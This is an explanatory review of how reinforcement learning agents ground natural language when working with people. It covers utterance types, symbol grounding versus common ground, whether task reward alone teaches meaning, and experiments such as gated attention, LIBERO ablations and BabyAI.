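# Grounding natural language in reinforcement learning agents that work with people

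## What it means for an agent to understand an utterance

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to build champion Go players and to control complex machinery. Since at least the early 2000s, some have also tried to let people talk to these agents, so that a coach could advise a simulated footballer or a householder could tell a robot what to do. The reward usually depends only on success at the task, so an agent can earn it without understanding any of the words. Even an agent that connects every word to the right object can still be a poor partner.

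### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot works in a kitchen alongside a person. The kitchen's *state* at any moment includes where the cups are, whether the tap is running, and what the gripper holds. The robot picks an *action*, such as closing the gripper, and the kitchen enters a new state. The robot then receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule that the designers wrote, for example 1 when a cup lands on the table and 0 otherwise. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

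Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for bringing a cup to the table counts as 0.81 on the third step and about 0.39 on the tenth, so training favours quick deliveries.

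The setup so far does not include language. To add it, designers give the policy a second input, the utterance u, which can be anything the person says or types to the robot, and write the policy as π(a | u, s). A robot that faces a red cup and a blue one can then fetch the red cup after "red" and the blue cup after "blue", whereas without u it would have to behave the same way whichever cup the person wanted. Researchers call a policy with this extra input, trained directly to act on it, a language-conditioned policy. Giving the policy u as an input does not guarantee that the policy uses it. If the kitchen only ever holds one cup, the robot can ignore u and still fetch the right cup.

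Some agents also have a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, if it acts in a given way. A robot with a good world model can compare plans before it moves, because the model predicts, for example, cups behind one cupboard door and plates behind the other. Language can also inform these predictions, even when it doesn't name an action. For example, "The cups are in the left cupboard" is evidence about what the robot will see behind each door. Some researchers train world models to take such sentences as input.

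### Four kinds of utterance

The simplest thing to say to the robot is an *instruction*, such as "fetch the red cup". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats an instruction as a partial policy, which specifies what to do only in states where the named action is available.

A *description*, such as "the cups are in the left cupboard", gives the robot a fact and leaves it to work out the action. The fact can concern the layout of the world, as here, or what the person values ("I can't stand lukewarm tea"). Sumers and colleagues studied descriptions of value. In their setting a listener picks mushrooms from patches of three without knowing which features make a mushroom good or bad, and a knowledgeable speaker gets one utterance. The speaker can name a mushroom to pick, or state what a feature is worth, for instance that blue counts for −2. A helpful speaker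 weighs the listener's reward in the present patch against its expected reward in patches that neither of them has seen yet:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

H is the number of choices the listener will make based on the utterance. When H is 1, only the present patch matters, and in simulation a speaker limited to instructions achieved the highest possible average reward, 1.75. As H grew, descriptions did better because they still applied when the named mushroom was absent. By analogy, a person standing over a kitchen robot should give orders, while one going out for the afternoon should explain how they like things. The model assumes that speaker and listener already agree on what every word refers to, but reaching that agreement is much of the difficulty for a real robot.

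A *correction* ("no, the other one") makes sense only in relation to something that has just happened. The robot needs to know which cup it reached for and that there was another. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one system in which users interrupt a robot to correct it aloud, and another in which they adjust the path of a grasping arm with phrases like "go down". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which short corrections repaired a mistaken step and left the rest of the plan intact. Corrections also play a different role in training than instructions do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates language that defines a task from language that gives feedback on behaviour, and "no, the other one" is feedback, although it also contains information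 about the task.

A person may also give a *report*, such as "I've done the plates", without requesting anything or finding fault. The robot should then leave the plates alone and start on the cups, which requires some representation of the shared job. Luketina and colleagues sort the field under headings such as instruction following, rewards from instructions and domain knowledge, but none of their headings covers a partner's account of what the partner has done. This seems a serious gap for an agent that is supposed to work with people, since people sharing a job so often tell each other what they have done.

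### Two senses of grounding

Researchers who ask whether an agent understands an utterance often ask whether it has "grounded" the utterance, and they use the word in two senses.

The older use in artificial intelligence goes back to 1990, when Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, beyond the meaning that people read into them. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters and never to anything outside the dictionary. Harnad proposes starting from the senses. A system first forms copies of its sensory input, which let it tell two horses apart. It then learns detectors that keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and stones. The name "horse" attaches to what the detector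 picks out, and names grounded in this way can combine into descriptions of things the system has never encountered. For the kitchen robot, "cup" is grounded when the word picks out cups in the camera image, and "fetch" is grounded when it picks out the right sort of movement.

In the psychology of conversation, grounding is something two people do together. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that a speaker who has uttered a sentence has only presented it. The contribution is complete once the listener has given evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention, and both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She queries the last words, and she answers no only after he confirms them. On Clark and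 Brennan's account, the man had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she had understood it.

*Common ground* builds up in this way. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. Happening to have the same beliefs is not enough. Two people who each plan to be at the British Museum at noon have no common ground about it until each also believes that both expect the meeting and that both are aware of this. Clark doubts that chatbots can establish much common ground with people, because they lack the biographies and community memberships that people draw on. That seems right for a chatbot talking to a stranger, but less clearly right for a kitchen robot that keeps a record of the morning's work, since Clark traces personal common ground to joint experience.

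It helps to distinguish *grounding*, the tie between words and what they refer to in the agent's perceptions, actions and predictions, from *common ground*, which is what two partners know they both understand. A robot can have grounding without common ground. Suppose there are two red cups, and yesterday a person told the robot that the chipped one is for paintbrushes. Today the person says "fetch the red cup". The robot matches "red" and "cup" to the right objects and brings the chipped cup because it is nearer. This would earn full marks on a test of fetching red cups, but the person says, "No, the other one." If the robot's policy takes in only the latest utterance and the current camera image, it cannot tell what "other" refers to.

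Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, describe an experiment that separately measured what a robot learned and what people believed it had learned. People taught the robot the names of objects by talking to it, while the experimenters controlled how many of the objects its vision system got wrong. In one condition the robot answered tersely ("Got it"). In the other it also described what it saw, for example by pointing at an object and saying that it saw an orange bottle there. The experimenters then counted how many names the robot had learned, and in how many dialogues the person believed it had learned them all.

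The terse robot was better at convincing people that they had reached common ground with it. But it learned no more names than the talkative robot when its vision was mostly accurate, and significantly fewer when it misrecognised 60 or 90 per cent of the objects. Chai and colleagues regard people's false confidence as more harmful than an open failure to reach common ground. That seems right, because someone who knows that the robot has not understood can try again. The result also means that a person's satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence that the agent has understood.

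The same research group found that common ground can make up for poor grounding. In an earlier study, one person saw a clear image and had to name its objects to a second person, who saw only a crude computer rendering. When the first person mentioned a blue cup, the second reported seeing only a blue square. The first person accepted that description and used the square to point out the object below it. When the group added this pattern to its software for working out which object a phrase refers to, along with a way to represent groups of objects, accuracy rose by more than 18 percentage points.

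### From SHRDLU to the 2019 survey

Winograd built SHRDLU, the best-known early program that acted on English, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). It controlled a simulated hand above a table of toy blocks, and people typed to it. When asked to pick up a big red block, it first moved away the green one on top. There were three pyramids on the table, so when asked to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. A little later, after a particular pyramid had come up in the conversation, it took the same words to refer to that one. It accepted statements as well as orders. It stored what the user claimed to like, but when the user said that five blocks had stood to the left of the box, it answered that there had been only four.

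SHRDLU was nearly the opposite of the robot with the chipped cup. Within its small world, it could ask for clarification and keep track of what had come up in conversation, which many later learning agents could not do. It learned almost none of this, because Winograd wrote the grammar, the inference rules and the facts about blocks by hand. He also gave the program the correct position of every object, so the mismatch in perception that Chai's robot faced could not arise. By Harnad's standard, SHRDLU's words had no grounding, since "pyramid" pointed to a database entry that meant a pyramid only because Winograd had decided it did.

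*Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that learned by trial and error to link words to actions. Its tasks were to follow Microsoft's troubleshooting guides on a real copy of Windows 2000 and player-written tutorials for a puzzle game, Crossblock. At each step the program scored every possible pairing of some words in the sentence with a command and an object on the screen. It turned the scores into probabilities, sampled an action and executed it. After each attempt it adjusted its weights in proportion to the reward, so that rewarded choices became more likely. It did not model how Windows responds to a click. On Windows guides it had not seen, it chose 65 per cent of actions correctly. A simple rule that left-clicked whatever the text named got 29 per cent right, and a version trained on guides with every correct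 action marked got 76 per cent.

The Crossblock result matters more for the question of understanding. The program solved 45 per cent of the puzzles with the tutorials, while a variant with no access to the text solved 34 per cent. The text helped, but the 45 per cent figure alone doesn't show how little of that success depended on reading. This was even though the reward encouraged reading, since for a solved puzzle it rose with the share of words that the program had assigned to commands.

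Luketina and colleagues later named the difference between these two tasks. In a *language-conditional* task, the language is part of the problem, as in a troubleshooting guide, where the text alone determines what needs fixing. In a *language-assisted* task, the agent could manage without the language, as in Crossblock, where every puzzle has the same goal. "Fetch the red cup" makes a robot's task language-conditional if the cups come in several colours. "The cups are in the left cupboard" only assists the robot, because it could open the doors and look. A good score on a language-assisted task isn't evidence of understanding until researchers compare it with the agent's score without the language.

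By the time of the survey, most researchers had moved to deep neural networks that take in the instruction and the scene together. Most of the studies it covers used scripted language, sentences that a program generates from templates, because these take little effort to produce and reinforcement learning can need millions or billions of interactions. The survey presents faster learning and better transfer to new tasks as the main reasons to use language, and working with people as one use among others. That emphasis has lasted. When Tayal and colleagues call language a "grounding signal" in 2026, they mean that it specifies an agent's goals, states, actions and rewards, which is still Harnad's side of the distinction.

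### Kinds of evidence

Whether grounding makes an agent a better partner is a further question, and some kinds of evidence on it are more useful than others. With formal theory, a researcher can work out from the definition of return whether the best policy has to depend on the utterance at all. The answer holds for any learning algorithm, but it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong. Training experiments with scripted language fill some of that gap and are good tests of grounding, because the experimenter can swap two colour words and watch whether the behaviour changes. They provide almost no evidence about common ground, because the agent isn't communicating with a person.

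Sentences that people wrote are a harder test because they contain synonyms, vague language and rare words, but the writer is usually absent when the agent acts and cannot object to what it does. In a live study, the person and the agent interact in real time, so they can notice and repair misunderstandings. Such studies give the most direct evidence on collaboration, provided that the experimenters measure what the pair accomplished as well as what the person believed. Observation of large systems and deployed products covers many more people, with purposes that experimenters would not have thought to assign. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to tell whether language grounding or something else about the product made the difference.

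## Why task reward alone need not teach an agent what people mean

Task reward gives an agent no separate credit for understanding people. It would still be sufficient if understanding them were always the best way to earn reward, and if trial and error always led the agent to discover this, but four arguments suggest otherwise. The agent may be able to earn the reward without using the words. It may settle on meanings that no person shares. The link between words and rewarded actions may be too weak to learn from, and designers may be unable to write a reward for much of what people say. These arguments don't prove that reward can't teach language, and the evidence for them is uneven.

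### Words the agent can do without

Task reward does not favour understanding language when the best action never depends on the words. For example, a robot that is always asked to fetch a cup, in a kitchen with only one, can ignore the request and get the same reward as a robot that understands every word.

Exact redundancy is probably rare, but near-redundancy has a similar effect. Suppose a correct delivery earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the robot can infer the request from the scene 90 per cent of the time because usually only one cup is in sight. A robot that ignores speech and fails in all the other cases earns 0.9 on average, so understanding speech perfectly would add at most 0.1. If the unclear cases are choices between two cups, guessing gets half of them right and the possible gain shrinks to 0.05. A gain that small can still drive learning over enough trials, but the robot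 may earn more by improving something else. If the robot that earns 0.9 also started dropping one cup in five, a firmer grip would increase its reward more than perfect comprehension would.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put the limit in terms of information. Writing ℓ for the instruction, v for what the camera shows and a for the action, they note that

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who has seen the scene. The left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty the action removes. If a tenth of scenes contain two cups that are equally likely to be the one requested, and the other scenes leave no doubt, the right-hand side averages 0.1 bits. If the scene always determines the request, the right-hand side is zero, and the training data contain no evidence of the words affecting the action beyond what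 the camera already shows.

Lian and colleagues tested this by training one robot policy without the instruction and comparing it with another that received it. They used RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for robot arms.

| Test | Success with instructions (%) | Success without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
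| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO-Goal is the only part of LIBERO where the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found almost the same drop with a far smaller policy, from 95.8 to 9.2 per cent. Removing the language slightly improved success on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots where the policy can tell the task from the scene.

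These policies learned to copy recorded behaviour (imitation learning) rather than to maximise reward. The argument still applies, because a policy that can already predict the recorded action from the scene won't copy it more accurately by attending to the words.

A policy can score well on a task without following the instruction it is given. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that completed at least 98 per cent of LIBERO-Object tasks. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. The robot still went for the old target in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, depending on the policy, and for the new one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. On physical robots, two of the policies went for the old target in 81 and 94 per cent of trials. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes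 a smaller test with the same outcome. When the experimenters replaced "pear" with "peach" in the instruction, the robot reached for the pear in all ten episodes.

Jiang and colleagues could recover the newly named object from the policies' internal activity with simple classifiers, so the policies had encoded the new word. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence also lowered success. But the new word seldom determined what the robot grasped, so a person who changed their mind about which fruit they wanted would usually still have got the first one.

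The cleanest evidence from reinforcement learning itself comes from *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021), which studied an agent that plays text adventures such as *Zork I*. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, picks from a list of valid commands and learns from the game's score. The researchers replaced every description and command with a fixed string of random numbers, so that two sentences differing by one word became unrelated strings. People would find such a game unplayable, but the agent's average score over twelve games rose from 21 to 25 per cent of the maximum.

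The agent did need the text in some form, since its average score fell to 12 per cent when Yao and colleagues cut each description to the name of the location. It used sentences as labels for situations and memorised which command earned reward under each label. It would therefore have passed a check that compares an agent's score with and without the words, despite understanding nothing. Scrambling the words while keeping them distinct is a better control, and so is swapping one valid instruction for another, as Jiang and colleagues did.

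The redundancy argument is therefore well supported, but it is more about environments than about reward. LIBERO-Goal shows that the problem shrinks when the same scene is paired with several requests, which a designer can arrange.

### Say-Select and arbitrary codes

When the agent can't do the task without the words, a different difficulty arises if its partner is also learning. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates this with a game called Say-Select. Five balls, some worth +1 and the others −1, lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob is blindfolded, and after each number he either picks up a ball or quits, which ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

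Most people playing Bob would pick up the ball that Alice names. They would quit if she repeated a number, because that ball is now worth −1 and she would name it again only if nothing good were left.

Hu and Sadigh trained Alice and Bob together with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each situation and favours the action with the highest estimate. Bob's situation was the last two numbers he had heard. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that initialises the computer's random choices, produced different codes. Both codes were optimal in *self-play*, where each player is paired with the partner it trained with, but neither was the code a person would use.

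A simplified game shows why more training wouldn't help. In it, one of the five balls wins, Alice says one of five numbers, and Bob picks a ball. A code matches each number to a different ball, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible codes. If Alice and Bob use the same code, Bob finds the winning ball every time. All 120 codes therefore earn the maximum reward, and the pair learns one of them by chance.

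Suppose a person who says "three" for ball 3 takes Alice's place after Bob has achieved a perfect training score. A random code agrees with the person about any particular ball with probability 1/5, so on average Bob finds the winning ball a fifth of the time, the same as if he picked at random without listening. In 44 of the 120 codes, he never finds it.

Researchers call a shared but arbitrary rule of this kind a *convention*. Testing Bob in *cross-play*, with an Alice from a separate training run, would show that his convention is private, but not which convention people use. That information has to come from outside the reward. Hu and Sadigh supply it as a written instruction during training.

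The argument applies to two learners inventing a code together, and much less to a listener learning from a speaker whose words are already fixed. In the second case, reward can teach the listener what the speaker means. If Alice always says "three" for ball 3 and never adapts, only one of the 120 codes earns the maximum reward, and Bob loses reward for as long as he takes "three" to mean ball 5.

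Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent to follow instructions from a program, such as "find a toothbrush", in a simulated room containing two objects. The agent earned reward only when it chose the right object. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When first told to lift the others, it did so almost without error, which would be hard to explain if it had merely memorised whole sentences.

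It did worse with "not". The agent learned to respond to "find a box" for every object, and to the negated form, which asked for whatever was not a box, for only some of them. Hill and colleagues then tested negation on the remaining words:

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

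With two objects in the room, guessing would score 0.50. The agent trained on six words scored lower, so it tended to walk to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. On the training sentences, that reading earns as much reward as the ordinary one. A fixed speaker therefore determines how the agent should act on the sentences it hears, but not what the same words mean in new ones. More varied training narrowed the gap in performance between training sentences and new ones but did not close it. The speaker was also a program, and agents trained on scripted language can fail with people.

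### "I put the bowls away"

Even when the reward favours one meaning, the agent still has to learn it. In *Learning to Model the World With Language*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a person who tells a household robot, "I put the bowls away." If the two are cleaning up, the robot should move on to the next job, but if they are about to serve dinner, it should get the bowls. Lin and colleagues hypothesise that sentences like this are hard to learn from reward because the words are only weakly correlated with the best action.

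The correlation can even be zero. Suppose the person says either "I put the bowls away" or "The bowls are still on the table", equally often, and the robot is cleaning up half the time and setting the table for dinner the other half. The robot has to decide whether to move the bowls.

| | "I put the bowls away" | "The bowls are still on the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up | leave them | move them |
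| Setting the table | move them | leave them |

Whichever sentence the robot hears, moving the bowls is right half of the time, so a robot that ignores the task can't learn from the sentence what to do. It can't learn this from the task alone either. The sentence and the task together fully determine the right action.

This case differs from redundancy and from the arbitrary codes of Say-Select because the incentive to understand the sentences is large and favors a single meaning. A robot that understands them earns 1, and one that ignores them earns 0.5. But the robot has no gradual path to understanding, since understanding a sentence a little, without connecting it to the task, earns no more than ignoring it. Neural networks can learn to combine two inputs in this way. A real kitchen, however, has many tasks and many possible reports, and the reward may arrive dozens of actions after the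 sentence, which makes it hard to tell which actions deserved it.

The sentence's implications about the world are much more stable than its implications about action. In both tasks, "I put the bowls away" means that the robot will see bowls if it opens the cupboard. Lin and colleagues therefore feed such sentences to a world model, and the agent uses the model's predictions to work out its actions. They report that language-conditioned policies got worse as the language became more diverse, while their agent improved. Judging that comparison requires the details of the world-model experiments. Until then, the argument is best treated as a plausible account of why learning would be slow, not as proof that it must fail.

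### A success test for every sentence

A programmed reward also needs a rule for deciding when the agent has succeeded. In the study by Hill and colleagues, someone had to choose the distances and times that defined success. "Lift a helicopter" counted as done when the agent had held the helicopter more than half a metre up for two seconds. "Find a helicopter" meant coming within two metres of it and keeping it in view for five time steps without picking it up.

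Many requests have no fixed rule for when to give reward. The number of sentences isn't the obstacle, since one rule for "lift" covers every object in the room. But whether a robot has followed "Tidy up a bit, but leave anything I'm still using" depends on what the person is doing and how much tidying they would call a bit. A rule can also be precise but reward the wrong thing. A test for "fetch the red cup" that checks only colour and shape would give full reward for a chipped red cup that holds paintbrushes, and more training would make the robot better at bringing it.

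In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) argue that rewards that depend on language put the burden on the designer and may become intractable as the environment and the language grow more complex. They instead train a reward model, a network that learns from expert examples to judge whether the agent has done what the instruction required. In a simple grid world, an agent trained this way learned commands about arranging blocks, including some that left the exact arrangement open. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, also learned rewards from language commands, and found that these rewards carried over to new tasks and environments where a policy trained directly on the commands did poorly.

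A more recent approach is to have a language model write the rule. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer supplies the task reward, and the model turns a user's stated preference into code for an additional reward. The prompt restricts that code to variables the environment already defines, so if the simulator has no variable for whether a cup is in use, the code can't reward the agent for leaving in-use cups alone.

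All three methods let a reward cover a wider range of sentences by drawing knowledge of meaning from expert examples or a language model's training text rather than from a programmed task reward. To that extent, they support the argument that task reward alone may not be enough. But the argument applies less strongly to statements than to instructions. An agent rewarded for a properly set table already has a reason to understand "I put the bowls away", so the sentence needs no success test of its own.

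### The case that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposing view in *Reward is enough*. They propose that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, including language. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. To keep that reward high, they suggest, the robot would need to predict future mess from what people say. On this view, understanding language also helps an agent avoid harm when someone shouts a warning, or find food by following a complicated description of where it is.

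On this view, the four arguments describe impoverished environments. In a working kitchen, a robot sees several cups at once and what people want changes from hour to hour, so words are rarely redundant for long. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment, so for a robot surrounded by English speakers, the code is already fixed. A single reward for cleanliness, or a person's thumbs-up, removes the need for a success test for each sentence. As for weak correlations, an agent may learn to predict its observations in order to earn more reward later, so the approach of Lin and colleagues could be one way of maximising reward rather than a rival to it.

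This is a strong reply to the arguments about redundancy and conventions, and a fair one on coverage, although a thumbs-up is a reward only because a person understood what was meant. It is least convincing on whether the agent would learn in time. If an environment can't be mastered without language, then an agent that has mastered it uses language, almost by definition. The substantive claim is that real agents would master it by trial and error. Silver and colleagues present this as a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take. Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, and nobody is going to correct an agent that many times.

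In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis more broadly, arguing that maximising reward fails to explain language, perception, social intelligence and several other abilities. The narrower dispute is more useful to someone building an agent because it can be tested experimentally.

Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023) came closest to a direct test in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach the blue office in a series of simulated buildings, and the office's location varied between buildings. A floor plan described the location in words, for example "the second office in the third row". The agent received the words as an image and started with no knowledge of letters. In each building it had one unscored episode to look around. In the next episode it earned a reward of 1 for entering the blue office and lost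 0.1 for every step. It got no reward for looking at the floor plan, and checking every room during the unscored episode would have located the office just as well.

The agent still learned to read: it went to the floor plan first and then walked straight to the office, even when Liu and colleagues had kept the location phrase out of training. But after training on descriptions with zero, one or three chained relations, such as "left of the office above…", it found the right office only 37 per cent of the time when a description had two, although it reached the right office or a neighbouring one 80 per cent of the time.

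The evidence so far favours Silver and colleagues, but two variations that used floor plans drawn as maps instead of written ones complicate it. When Liu and colleagues cut the number of training buildings to five, the agent stopped consulting the map and checked a few rooms instead. This was enough to tell the five buildings apart but useless in a new one. The map was again redundant during training, even though the agent had used it when there were more training buildings.

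Liu and colleagues also tried three other learning algorithms, but with those the agent never learned to use the map. One of the three, RL², trains a single policy directly on the final return. They describe a deadlock that can trap such methods, in which the agent has no incentive to gather information until it can use it, and can't learn to use information it never gathers. DREAM, the algorithm that succeeded, avoids this by training exploration on a separate objective, which gives the agent credit for discovering what it needs to know about the building. It also had demonstrations of the walk to the office, though not of reading. The agent needed no reward for reading, as the paper's title implies, but it didn't learn from the task reward alone.

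A larger experiment could decide between the two positions. Experimenters would train two groups of agents from scratch, for the same number of steps, in an environment where agents can't infer the request from the scene alone. The utterances would come from many people and include reports as well as instructions. One group would learn from task reward alone, and the other would also have a language objective, such as predicting what they will see next. The experimenters would then increase the number of speakers, sentences and tasks in stages. At each stage, they would test both groups on new sentences from new speakers, changing the utterance but not the scene.

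If the group with only task reward kept improving and caught up with the other, reward would be enough for grounding in the sense that matters to a designer. If it levelled off while the other group kept improving, the four arguments would hold for any amount of experience a designer could provide, whatever might happen with unlimited experience. Hill and colleagues measured a rise from 0.40 to 0.78 for "not", which gives three points on the first group's curve, for one word and a scripted speaker.

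## Training experiments with scripted instructions

From 2017 on, several research groups trained agents to follow instructions in simulated worlds. Most of the instructions came from a program or a short fixed list, so the researchers could repeat them millions of times and knew exactly what each one meant. The agents began without knowing any words, and most also had to learn to see and move.

### From words and pixels to an action

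A language-conditioned policy has to turn a sentence and an image into an action. *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that does this in rooms built with the engine of the video game *Doom*. Each room holds five objects. The agent receives an instruction such as "Go to the short green torch" and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns a positive reward for reaching the right object and a negative one for reaching any other.

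The policy first encodes the sentence with a recurrent network, which reads the words one at a time and updates a list of numbers after each. The final list, x_L, represents the whole instruction. A second network encodes the image by sliding small filters across it. The result, x_I, is a stack of 64 *feature maps*, grids that each show where in the view some visual pattern occurs. The network learns these patterns during training, so one map may come to respond to green things and another to pillars.

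The policy then has to fuse the two. The simplest way is concatenation, which lays the numbers end to end:

M = [x_I ; x_L]

Later layers must work out how the words bear on the picture. In *gated attention*, the sentence instead produces 64 gates, g₁ to g₆₄, each between 0 and 1, and the policy multiplies every value in a map by that map's gate:

Mᵢ = gᵢ · x_I,ᵢ

Suppose a green torch on the left produces an activation of 0.8 in a "green" map, and a red torch on the right produces 0.8 in a "red" map. The instruction "Go to the green torch" might set the green map's gate to 0.95 and the red map's to 0.05, which leaves 0.76 on the left and 0.04 on the right. "Go to the red torch" would swap the gate values. The later layers can therefore use the same rule for both instructions and steer the agent toward the strongest remaining activation.

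The fused result passes through a layer with memory, which outputs a probability for each action and an estimate V of the return the agent can expect. In simplified form, learning changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ ∝ (R − V) ∇ log π(a | u, s)

where R is the return that followed action a. If the return was better than expected, the action becomes more likely the next time the agent meets a similar scene and sentence. The same update adjusts the gates and the sentence encoder, so the reward is all that ties "green" to the green map.

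In one recorded run with the instruction "Go to the short green torch", the agent saw no objects at first. It turned about 300 degrees until some came into view, avoided a tall green torch and went to the short one. The words "green" and "torch" fit both torches, so the agent needed "short" to choose between them.

When the objects stood in a fixed row in front of the agent, gated attention and concatenation both reached 100 per cent accuracy on trained instructions. When the agent and the objects started in random places, gated attention reached 83 per cent and concatenation only 24 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that an agent would get by walking to an object at random. Both methods were trained with the same reward, so the way a network combines words and images can determine whether it learns to follow instructions.

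### Learning with and without extra objectives

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, had less success with reward alone. Their agent stood in a room with two objects and received one of 59 words, which might name a shape, a colour, a pattern or a relative size. It earned 1 for picking the object that the word described and −1 for picking the other. The researchers ran 16 copies of each agent design with different settings and reported the best five. Even those showed no progress after millions of episodes when they learned only from reward.

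The agent did learn once the researchers added prediction objectives. One was to predict the next image from the current image and action, and another was to predict the words of the instruction from what the agent saw. Two more gave it extra practice at predicting rewards and returns from stored experience. It learned fastest with all four. Predicting the instruction directly trains an agent to connect words to what it sees, so this agent did not learn language from task reward alone.

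Harder tasks also needed a curriculum. The agent learned to fetch an object from a particular room through four lessons with progressively larger layouts or vocabularies, and only agents that had solved one lesson solved the next. In another experiment, a single agent learned to follow three types of instruction in one room. It failed to learn them from scratch in a larger, two-room layout, but succeeded there after training in the single room.

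Chaplot and colleagues' *Doom* agent learned without extra objectives or a curriculum, so the failure that Hermann and colleagues found is not universal. It had an easier search, with episodes of at most 30 steps instead of 300, and a better way of combining its inputs. Together, the two studies show that learning words from reward can work but fails easily.

Much of the early training had little to do with words. When Hermann and colleagues taught twenty new shape names to agents, agents that already knew two words learned notably faster than those starting from nothing, and agents that already knew twenty words learned faster still. A robot that could already see and move would presumably need fewer lessons from a person than an agent starting from nothing.

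### BabyAI and the cost of teaching

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built BabyAI to measure how much teaching an agent needs, in the hope that a person could one day be the teacher. It has 19 levels in a flat grid world, where the agent sees only a 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. A grammar can generate about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". One program checks whether the agent has succeeded, and another, the bot, can demonstrate a solution. An agent that succeeds in n steps out of a permitted n_max earns a reward of 1 − 0.9n/n_max, so finishing in 20 steps out of 100 earns 0.82.

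The researchers counted a level as solved at 99 per cent success. For six levels they estimated how many of the bot's demonstrations an agent needed for imitation learning, and how many episodes it needed for reinforcement learning:

| Level | Task | Demonstrations (thousands) | Episodes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among varied objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
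| GoToLocal | Reach a named object in one room | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Reach a named object in a maze of rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

If a person needed ten seconds per demonstration, teaching GoToLocal would take more than 400 hours. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that training would have to become at least 1,000 times more efficient for human teaching to be practical, which would cut the 400 hours to about 25 minutes.

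In the first two levels the target is always the red ball, so an agent can solve them without using the instruction. The amount of training needed roughly triples by both measures at GoToLocal, where the instruction specifies the target, although some of the increase probably comes from having more kinds of object to recognise. Practising on GoToLocal first reduced the number of demonstrations needed for GoTo to between 183,000 and 216,000, while practising in a maze with only one object raised it to between 444,000 and 602,000. The researchers found the increase counter-intuitive, but it may have occurred because the agent had learned in that maze to ignore the instruction.

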